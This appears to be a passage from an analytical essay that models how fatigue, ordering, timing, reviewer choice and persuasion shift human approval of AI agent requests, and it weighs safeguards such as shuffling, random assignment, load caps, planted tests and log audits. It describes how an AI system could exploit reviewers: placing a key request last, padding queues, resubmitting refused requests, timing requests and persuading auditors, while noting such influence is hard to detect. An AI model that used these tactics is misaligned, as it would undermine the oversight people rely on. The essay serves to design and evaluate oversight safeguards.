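Suppose a request has quality *q*. The reviewer perceives that quality with some random error and approves the request if the result passes a threshold *c*. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the chance of approval is

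Φ(*q* − *c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. A condition that lowers the threshold by δ changes the chance to Φ(*q* − *c* + δ).

A request with a 50 percent chance of approval sits exactly on the threshold, and a δ of 0.075 raises its chance to 53 percent. The same δ raises a 1 percent chance to only about 1.2 percent, from Φ(−2.33) to Φ(−2.25).

Anthropic's paid testers went from refusing 17 percent of dangerous commands to refusing 5 percent. That decline corresponds to a δ of 0.69, which is about nine times as large. If it carried over to an attentive reviewer, it would raise a request's chance of approval from 1 percent to about 5 percent. In the table, the smaller shifts are named for their effect on a request with a 50 percent chance of approval.

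| Usual chance of approval | After a 1-point shift | After a 3-point shift | After the load shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.22% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| 99% | 99.06% | 99.18% | 99.87% |

The small shifts barely change the chance of approval for requests that a reviewer would nearly always refuse. Whether the load shift also has little effect on these requests depends on why the testers stopped refusing. The model assumes that the reviewer reads everything and demands more evidence before refusing, but an unread request passes however bad it is. If a long session made an attentive reviewer skip 12 more prompts in every 100, a request with a 1 percent chance of approval would rise to about 13 percent. If reading fell in the same proportion as the testers' refusals did, from 17 to 5, it would rise to about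 71 percent. Many of the testers had probably not read the command, so the figure of 5 percent may be much too low for this effect.

Data from academic peer review support the threshold model for conditions that act on people who do read. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They graded the prestige of authors' institutions on ten tiers and estimated how each step up changed a paper's chance of reaching a given average rating. Among papers whose authors a reviewer could have looked up online, one step added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a rating of 2, 2.5 points to the chance of reaching 4.5, which is near where acceptance is decided, and 0.3 points to the chance of reaching 7.

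Papers without a public preprint showed a similar hump, peaking at about 3.5, so much of the pattern may reflect better papers from better-known institutions. Prestige is also not clearly incidental, since a reviewer could treat it as a sign of quality. But the model is about where a small influence matters, whatever its source, and here the influence mattered near the borderline.

Researchers use the model for machines as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies its distinction between threshold and discrimination to AI systems that audit recommendations.

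How many verdicts a shift in ratings changes depends on how many cases lie just past the threshold. In an extreme example from *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers with and without an added disclosure statement. When the researchers used one reviewer's most likely rating for each paper, the statement lowered ratings by 0.11 points on average, and the reviewer rejected 13 percent of the papers it had accepted without the statement. When they used its expected rating instead, the average drop was 0.44 points, and it rejected 77 percent. Most of the accepted papers were so close to the threshold that a drop of less than half a point led to rejection. People's ratings are noisier, which spreads cases out, so the same shift would change fewer of their verdicts.

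### Many decisions, several reviewers

Small shifts add up over many decisions. If each of 1,000 borderline requests becomes 3 percentage points more likely to be approved, the reviewer will approve 30 more on average. If the reviewer would otherwise refuse 99 percent of the requests, the same influence adds about two approvals.

Asking several people to vote does not necessarily help, because the same condition may affect them all. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that larger groups are more often right if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never speak to one another can still make correlated errors if something affects them all, and it lists noise and heat among the possible causes. *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2011) mentions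 room temperature as a shared influence on a group of economic advisers.

If each of three reviewers approves with probability *p*, and their remaining errors are independent, a majority approves with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A majority of three reviewers approves 50 percent of the time at *p* = 0.50 and 54.5 percent of the time at *p* = 0.53, so the vote turns a shift of 3 points into one of 4.5. At *p* = 0.53, a majority would approve 58 percent of the time with 11 reviewers and 73 percent with 101. If one of the three reviewers were under the condition and the other two were not, the majority's approval rate would rise to only 51.5 percent.

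A shared condition does the most damage when it lowers each reviewer's chance of being right from above 50 percent to below it. Suppose each reviewer rejects a bad request 51 percent of the time. A majority of 101 reviewers would reject it 58 percent of the time. If a shared condition lowers each reviewer's rate to 48 percent, the majority's rate falls to 34 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme example, in which half of all problems are easy and half are hard. Each expert gets 99 percent of the easy problems right and 49 percent of the hard ones. One expert is therefore right on 74 percent of all problems, but a very large group is right on only about half, because it almost always gets the hard ones wrong.

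A majority vote prevents most of the shift on plainly bad requests. If a single reviewer approves a request 1 percent of the time, a majority of three approves it about 0.03 percent of the time. After the load shift, those rates rise to 5.1 percent and about 0.75 percent. So a panel magnifies the effect of a shared condition on borderline requests but still blocks most of the plainly bad ones, provided its members read them.

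### Choosing between two answers

When raters compare two answers to help train a language model, a condition that makes them generous raises both scores. If it adds *h* to each, the difference is

(*q*₁ + *h*) − (*q*₂ + *h*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂,

and the verdict stays the same. A warm room or a good mood therefore gives a system much less in paired comparisons than in approvals.

The condition's effect cancels completely only if it is the same for both answers. Tiredness might make a rater prefer whichever answer is shorter or sounds more confident, and that preference would remain after the subtraction. The model by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk allows for such an interaction.

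The effect of order does not cancel, since one of the two answers has to come first. In people the effect seems small. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), human raters compared answers from language models in several languages, and on average more than 90 percent of their verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Fewer than a tenth changed, and some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly half the time.

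AI judges, which many developers use in place of human raters, often favor one position more strongly than people do. The three models in the latter study all favored the second answer, one of them more than 60 percent of the time. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test that showed AI judges each pair of answers in both orders, they favored the first. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 15 percent of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2 percent. To exploit order, a system would have to learn each judge's bias separately and control the order, which the company collecting the comparisons usually sets.

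### How many decisions reveal an effect

A shift too small to notice may also be too small to exploit. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule of thumb for how much data a comparison needs. For two rates it is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *n* is the number of decisions in each condition, *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the gap between them. With that many decisions, a test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

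The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two rates, which is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The observed gap must be at least about two standard errors to count as significant. For it to reach that threshold four times in five, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives roughly 16. Because *d* is squared, detecting a gap half as large requires four times as much data.

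| Rates compared | Decisions needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 51% of borderline requests approved | 40,000 |
| 50% and 53% of borderline requests approved | 4,400 |
| 17% and 5% of dangerous commands refused | 110 |
| 1% and 1.22% of plainly bad requests approved | 37,000 |
| 1% and 5.1% of plainly bad requests approved | 280 |

Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in ten is borderline. Detecting a 3-point effect from that person alone would take about two and a half years, and a 1-point effect would take about 22 years. An agent that learned only from its own user would have practically no chance of detecting either. The scheduler in the earlier example, with 6,500 requests per time slot, would detect a 1-point gap only about half the time. It would need about 13,000 requests per slot for an 80 percent chance.

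The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can detect. With 1,000 borderline decisions under each condition, a 3-point shift changes 30 outcomes, but a test would miss it nearly three times in four. An auditor who checks many conditions also needs a stricter significance level, or some will appear to have an effect by chance. At a 1 percent significance level, the 16 in Lehr's rule becomes 23.5, so detecting a 1-point effect requires about 59,000 decisions under each condition. If the decisions come from a few reviewers who differ widely in strictness, the auditor needs even more, unless each reviewer works under both conditions.

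An auditor would have enough data only with access to the logs of a widely used agent. Training has an advantage over an audit because a learning rule needs no significance test. It can respond to a gap that is only probably real, and doing so does little harm if the gap turns out to be noise.

An AI's influence on serious mistakes would be hard to detect. If one request in 100 is plainly bad, an auditor would need 7.4 million requests to get 37,000 bad ones in each of two conditions, which is what it takes to detect a rise in the rate of serious mistakes from 1 to 1.22 percent. The load effect would be easier to detect. An auditor could plant 220 dangerous commands, half at randomly chosen early points and half at late ones, and have a good chance of finding a drop as large as the one Anthropic reported.

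### Discounting published effects

Published studies tend to report larger effects than organizations get when they try the same kind of thing on everyone. The clearest measurement of this gap is for nudges. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomized trials on 23 million people, including every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral research to government services. A typical trial changed the wording of a letter to encourage people to save for retirement or repair their homes. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average in a comparable set of studies from academic journals was 8.7 points, about six times as much.

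They attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested. For instance, journal studies more often involved talking to people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

The 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos shows how the selection works. The median nudge in the journal studies had 484 people in its group and could reliably detect only effects above 6.3 points. The median nudge-unit group had 10,006 people and could detect 0.8 points. More than four times as many journal papers had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos used a model to estimate that a trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this selection lowered the journal average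 to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

Experts did not fully allow for the problem. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Professional nudge practitioners came closer, predicting 1.95 points.

The discount applies only roughly here, because a nudge usually changes what a message says and so is not a purely incidental condition. It should also vary with the evidence. The order effects among asylum judges and umpires come from very large samples, so chance is less likely to have exaggerated them, although the 3.3-point figure is probably still too high. The load effect comes from a single study that nobody has repeated, so discounting it to between a third and a sixth of its reported size is reasonable.

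Two features of the nudge data suggest a larger influence. The sample left out changes to default options, which tend to have larger effects, and an approval screen has to have some default. The 1.4 points are also an average over all the nudges tried, but an agency can keep the one that worked best, and a training process that tries many arrangements of prompts can do the same. When results are noisy, though, part of the best performer's lead is usually luck.

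### Low, middle and high cases

In an invented example, a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 890 are routine, 100 are borderline and 10 are plainly bad. The reviewer approves 99 percent of the routine requests, 50 percent of the borderline ones and 1 percent of the bad ones. Overall approval is about 93 percent, the figure Anthropic first reported for Claude Code. The example assumes a more attentive reviewer than the people Anthropic tested.

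The low case uses a third of a 3-point order effect, and the middle case uses all of it. Using a sixth of the load effect instead would give the middle case a similar value, about 4 points on a borderline request. The high case applies the full load effect to every request. The table assumes that the reviewer reads every request.

| Case | Borderline requests approved | Plainly bad requests approved | Extra approvals per 1,000 requests | Plainly bad approvals per 100,000 requests |
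|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Low | 51% | 1.07% | 1.6 | 11 |
| Middle | 53% | 1.22% | 4.7 | 12 |
| High | 75.5% | 5.1% | 34 | 51 |

In the middle case, about three of the extra approvals go to borderline requests and nearly two to routine ones, which the reviewer refuses only by occasional mistake. The system gains almost nothing on plainly bad requests. In the high case, however, it turns half of the borderline refusals into approvals and gets five times as many plainly bad requests approved.

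The low and middle cases are more credible for an agent that can vary only the order or timing of its prompts. Even the low case may be too high for any given condition, since the true effect could be zero. The high case holds only if differences between fast and slow testers explain none of the decline, the decline carries over to attentive people, and the reviewer has already answered dozens of prompts. The effect could also be larger than in the high case. If a long session makes the reviewer skip 12 more prompts in every 100, about 130 plainly bad requests per 100,000 would get through.

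How often a reviewer approves bad requests to begin with matters more than any of these shifts. A reviewer like Anthropic's testers would approve about 830 of the 1,000 plainly bad requests in every 100,000 before fatigue set in and about 950 afterward, so an agent would have little need to arrange the conditions of review.

### Compared with persuasion

An AI could also sway its overseers by arguing for a particular verdict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind or, in the control group, an AI chatted about something neutral. In the attitude experiments, which used British policy questions, the AI raised agreement with its side by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, after a median of 14 minutes. Elite competitive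 debaters raised it by 8.3 points. Among people who had opposed the AI's position, 48 percent ended up supporting it.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which is worrying for oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

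A study with a yes-or-no question allows a closer comparison, because a rise of 13.9 points in average agreement does not mean 13.9 more approvals in 100. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved answers by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument.

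| Influence | Change in a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 point |
| Incidental condition, low case, borderline request | 1 point |
| Incidental condition, middle case, borderline request | 3 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points |
| Incidental condition, high case, borderline request | 25 points |

Open persuasion is about seven times as strong as the middle case. The high case looks slightly stronger than persuasion, but it rests on an extrapolation, whereas Velez and colleagues measured the effect of persuasion in a preregistered experiment. The persuasion figures are also averages over everyone in the study, not only undecided people.

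Covert persuasion may have had so little effect because the AI had to wait for users to raise the subject. An agent asking for permission raises the subject itself and writes the description that the reviewer reads.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though any political campaign could use the technology. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Fading offers little protection against a bad approval, however, because the reviewer only has to stay persuaded until they click.

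An AI's influence through incidental conditions is harder to detect than its influence through misleading arguments. Another person can read the transcript of an argument and check it for false claims. A well-timed request leaves a timestamp that looks normal on its own, so a small effect would show up only in a comparison across thousands of decisions.

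## Safeguards and what they remove

An incidental condition can help a single request that an AI system chooses to make under that condition, or it can make a reviewer more lenient towards every request, and few safeguards address both effects.

### Random order

Suppose an AI system submits ten unrelated requests, and a fresh reviewer would approve each half the time. Each request the reviewer judges raises the chance of approving the next one by 2 percentage points, so the tenth has a 68 percent chance of approval. The system cares most about one request, J.

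| Order | Chance that J is approved | Approvals expected among all ten |
|---|---|---|
| J first | 50% | 5.9 |
| J last | 68% | 5.9 |
| Random | 59% | 5.9 |

Randomizing the order stops the system from choosing which request comes last, so J's chance of approval falls to the average over the ten places. The reviewer still grows more lenient with each request, so the expected number of approvals stays at 5.9, compared with 5 for a reviewer who stayed fresh.

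The total number of approvals depends on the order of the requests if only some of them are open to influence. Suppose the reviewer always approves eight routine requests. A system that puts its two borderline requests last will get 1.34 approvals for those two on average, compared with 1 from a fresh reviewer. Random order lowers the average to 1.18, so shuffling removes about half of the gain.

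Shuffling also prevents a system from placing a weak request just before an important one, but the system can still pad the queue. Adding ten trivial requests raises the average boost from 9 points to 19.

Randomizing the order of cases is easy when they are independent. The grading software Canvas uses alphabetical order by default, which lowered the grades of students late in the alphabet by a fraction of a point. Canvas already has a random option, and FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later* reports that the researchers suggest changing the default. A coding agent's commands are harder to shuffle because each one often depends on the last. Random order suits batches of finished work, such as a day's code changes or pairs of answers waiting for raters.

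### Assignment and scheduling

The choice of reviewer can matter far more than the order. Among New York immigration judges, picking the more generous of two would raise an applicant's average chance of success from 49 percent to 63 percent. A separate program that picks the reviewer at random removes this gain, as long as the AI system can't influence the pick. Random selection does not make reviewers agree, and the New York judges differed widely even though the courts did not assign cases by merit.

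Random assignment also needs a rule that sends resubmitted requests back to the first reviewer. Otherwise, a system can withdraw a refused request and try a second randomly drawn reviewer, which can raise a 49 percent chance of approval to as much as 74 percent. The main drawback of random assignment is lost expertise, since the person who knows the code best may not be drawn. Many coding agents have only one user, so there is nobody else to draw.

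An organization can also prevent an agent from choosing when reviewers see its requests by releasing them at fixed or random hours. The organization should not train the scheduling program on approvals, because the program could learn to favor the hours when reviewers are lax. This safeguard delays requests, and any exception for urgent ones gives the agent a reason to call its requests urgent. The support for it comes more from reasoning than from experiments.

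### Caps on load, and breaks

A cap on review load prevents only the part of a decline in refusals that load causes. If load caused the whole decline among Anthropic's paid testers, a cap well below 50 prompts would keep them refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands, but they would still approve the other 83 percent. If the decline came from differences between fast and slow testers, the cap would have no effect.

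The organization must also decide what happens once a reviewer reaches the cap. The agent can wait, or someone else can take over. Automatically approving the remaining requests would be worse than leaving them to a tired reviewer.

Some jobs already require breaks, such as one every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call the EU's 20-minute limit for airport screeners a precaution without clear evidence. They gave two groups of screeners a simulated 60-minute task. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other took none. Performance did not decline in either group, but the breaks reduced distress, which may be reason enough to keep them.

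In English breast screening, false alarms were more common after breaks. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7 percent of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day, 4.3 percent in the first 30 cases after a break of 20 minutes or more, and 3.5 percent between the 91st case and the 200th. Because readers found cancers at about the same rate throughout, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

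The same shift could be welcome when people review AI agents. In a false alarm, a developer usually refuses a harmless command and the agent looks for another way, which does much less harm than recalling a healthy woman for tests.

### Plans instead of single commands

When an agent asks for approval of a whole plan, the reviewer makes one decision instead of many. This reduces the reviewer's workload and shows what the commands are for. Each request is also more likely to include a dangerous command, which gives the reviewer more reason to read it. If one command in 100 is dangerous and a plan contains 20 commands, about 18 percent of plans include at least one dangerous command.

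Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but this doesn't show that they judge plans more accurately. In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer prompts did not reduce the share of excessive actions they approved. There is stronger evidence that added information helps, since the volunteers studied by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer bad requests when they could see the context.

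When an overseer approves a whole plan at once, one careless approval covers every step, including a bad step among 19 good ones. The agent may also depart from the plan later, so plan approval works best with a program that compares each command with the plan and stops the agent when they don't match.

### A second review under different conditions

A second reviewer can correct the effect of a condition that influenced only the first. The English mammography trial tested this by having the second reader work through some batches in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired on the same cases. This did not increase the number of cancers found, most likely because detection hardly fell over a batch.

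Readers recalled fewer women as a batch went on, but reversing the order did not change the overall recall rate. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers find different features suspicious, so two readers at the start of a batch may not recall the same extra women. Some readers also found reverse order harder because they had to reverse the paperwork too.

Second reviewers should also decide before they see the first verdict. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), second readers agreed with a decision to recall a woman at her first screening 74.7 percent of the time when they could see it and 69.8 percent when they couldn't. Centers were not randomly assigned to hide the first decision, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centers that hid it, so local habits may explain part of the gap. Seeing that the first reader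 had decided not to recall a woman made practically no difference, so the study is only weak evidence that a visible approval would sway a second reviewer.

An independent second review can catch what the first one missed, even under the same conditions. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. First readers found 616 cancers, and second readers added 82 by recalling another 612 women. Each extra cancer came with about six or seven extra false alarms, and every mammogram had to be read twice.

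### Planted test cases

A planted case has a known right answer, so an organization can measure how often its reviewers catch a dangerous request. Planting cases may also make reviewers more alert, because they expect to see dangerous requests. In the experiment by Buser and colleagues, the frequency of targets shifted the screeners' threshold.

Airport security routinely adds simulated threats to X-ray images, but screeners in one undercover operation still missed more than 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives. Planted cases also take up reviewers' time and can cause extra false alarms. If reviewers learn to recognize planted cases, the results will overstate the reviewers' accuracy. A program outside the AI system's control should choose where the cases go, and approving one must never cause real harm.

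### Automated checks that do not tire

An automated check can remove the effect of load on the decisions it handles. When Anthropic compared auto mode with its paid testers, auto mode did not get worse at blocking dangerous commands as sessions got longer.

Adding a person helped very little in this test. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If every command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that auto mode missed (5 percent) than those it caught (15 percent).

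Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different work.

Automated checks can also have order effects. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that a language model graded student work differently when its earlier grading stayed in the chat history. On one measure of accuracy, it scored 42 percent when it graded each submission separately. With the history kept, it scored 33 percent in alphabetical order and 25 percent in reverse. These figures match 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12 after rounding, so the sample may have been very small. Starting a new conversation for each item would remove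 this effect.

A program that never tires can still make the same mistake every time, and an attacker or a training process may find that mistake. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

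Checks also use computing power and can erode people's skills. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that overseers lose the practice they need when AI does the work, and recommends regular practice without AI. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Testing a remedy and auditing approvals

Reversing the reading order and enforcing breaks both sounded sensible and followed from decades of laboratory research on attention. The results of these two safeguards are a good reason to test any remedy with the reviewers and mix of cases it will have in actual use.

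Such a test should randomize reviewers or whole sessions instead of single requests. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing single decisions gives biased results when people adapt to what they have already seen, as in alert fatigue. Suppose a filter hides a random half of each reviewer's routine prompts. Every reviewer then has the same lighter load, so comparing hidden with visible prompts can't show whether the lighter load helped.

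An organization can also audit its existing logs with a regression, which estimates how approval varies with each condition while holding the others constant. A simple version is

*A* = α + β₁ · *hour* + β₂ · *position* + β₃ · *load* + error,

where *A* is 1 if the reviewer approved the request and 0 if not. *Position* is the request's place in its queue, and *load* is the review load at that point. Each reviewer gets a separate α, which accounts for general strictness. If β₃ is 0.001, then 50 earlier items go with a 5-point rise in approvals. The auditor should use a separate term for each hour if approvals might rise and fall during the day. If each session has only one queue, position and load rise together and the regression can't separate them.

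With enough decisions, an auditor can find steady patterns this way, but the patterns can mislead if the quality of requests also changes. The reviewer in the earlier scheduling example approved 95 percent of sound requests at any hour, but approved 50 percent of faulty ones in the morning and 60 percent in the afternoon. If an agent sends 10 faulty requests per 100 in the morning and 20 per 100 in the afternoon, the overall approval rate falls from 90.5 to 88 percent. The regression then makes the reviewer look stricter in the afternoon, even though the reviewer is more lenient with faulty requests at that time.

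Random order or randomly placed test cases would solve this problem. The auditor can also ask people who can't see the timestamps to grade a sample of requests, then regress those grades on the same three conditions. This would show whether an agent's weaker requests tend to arrive late in a session, though not whether the agent intended this. Neither regression can detect a condition that never varies, such as an office that is always too hot, or one that nobody recorded, such as the reviewer's mood.

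### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply each system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

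The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They apply from December 2, 2027 in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects amendments adopted in July 2026. An ordinary coding agent probably falls into neither group.

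Article 14 does not mention working hours, breaks, review load, the order of cases or the room where overseers work. The closest provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organizations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time and rest, but the article leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources.

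Much will therefore depend on how regulators judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether a reviewer still notices when to press it after 50 routine requests.
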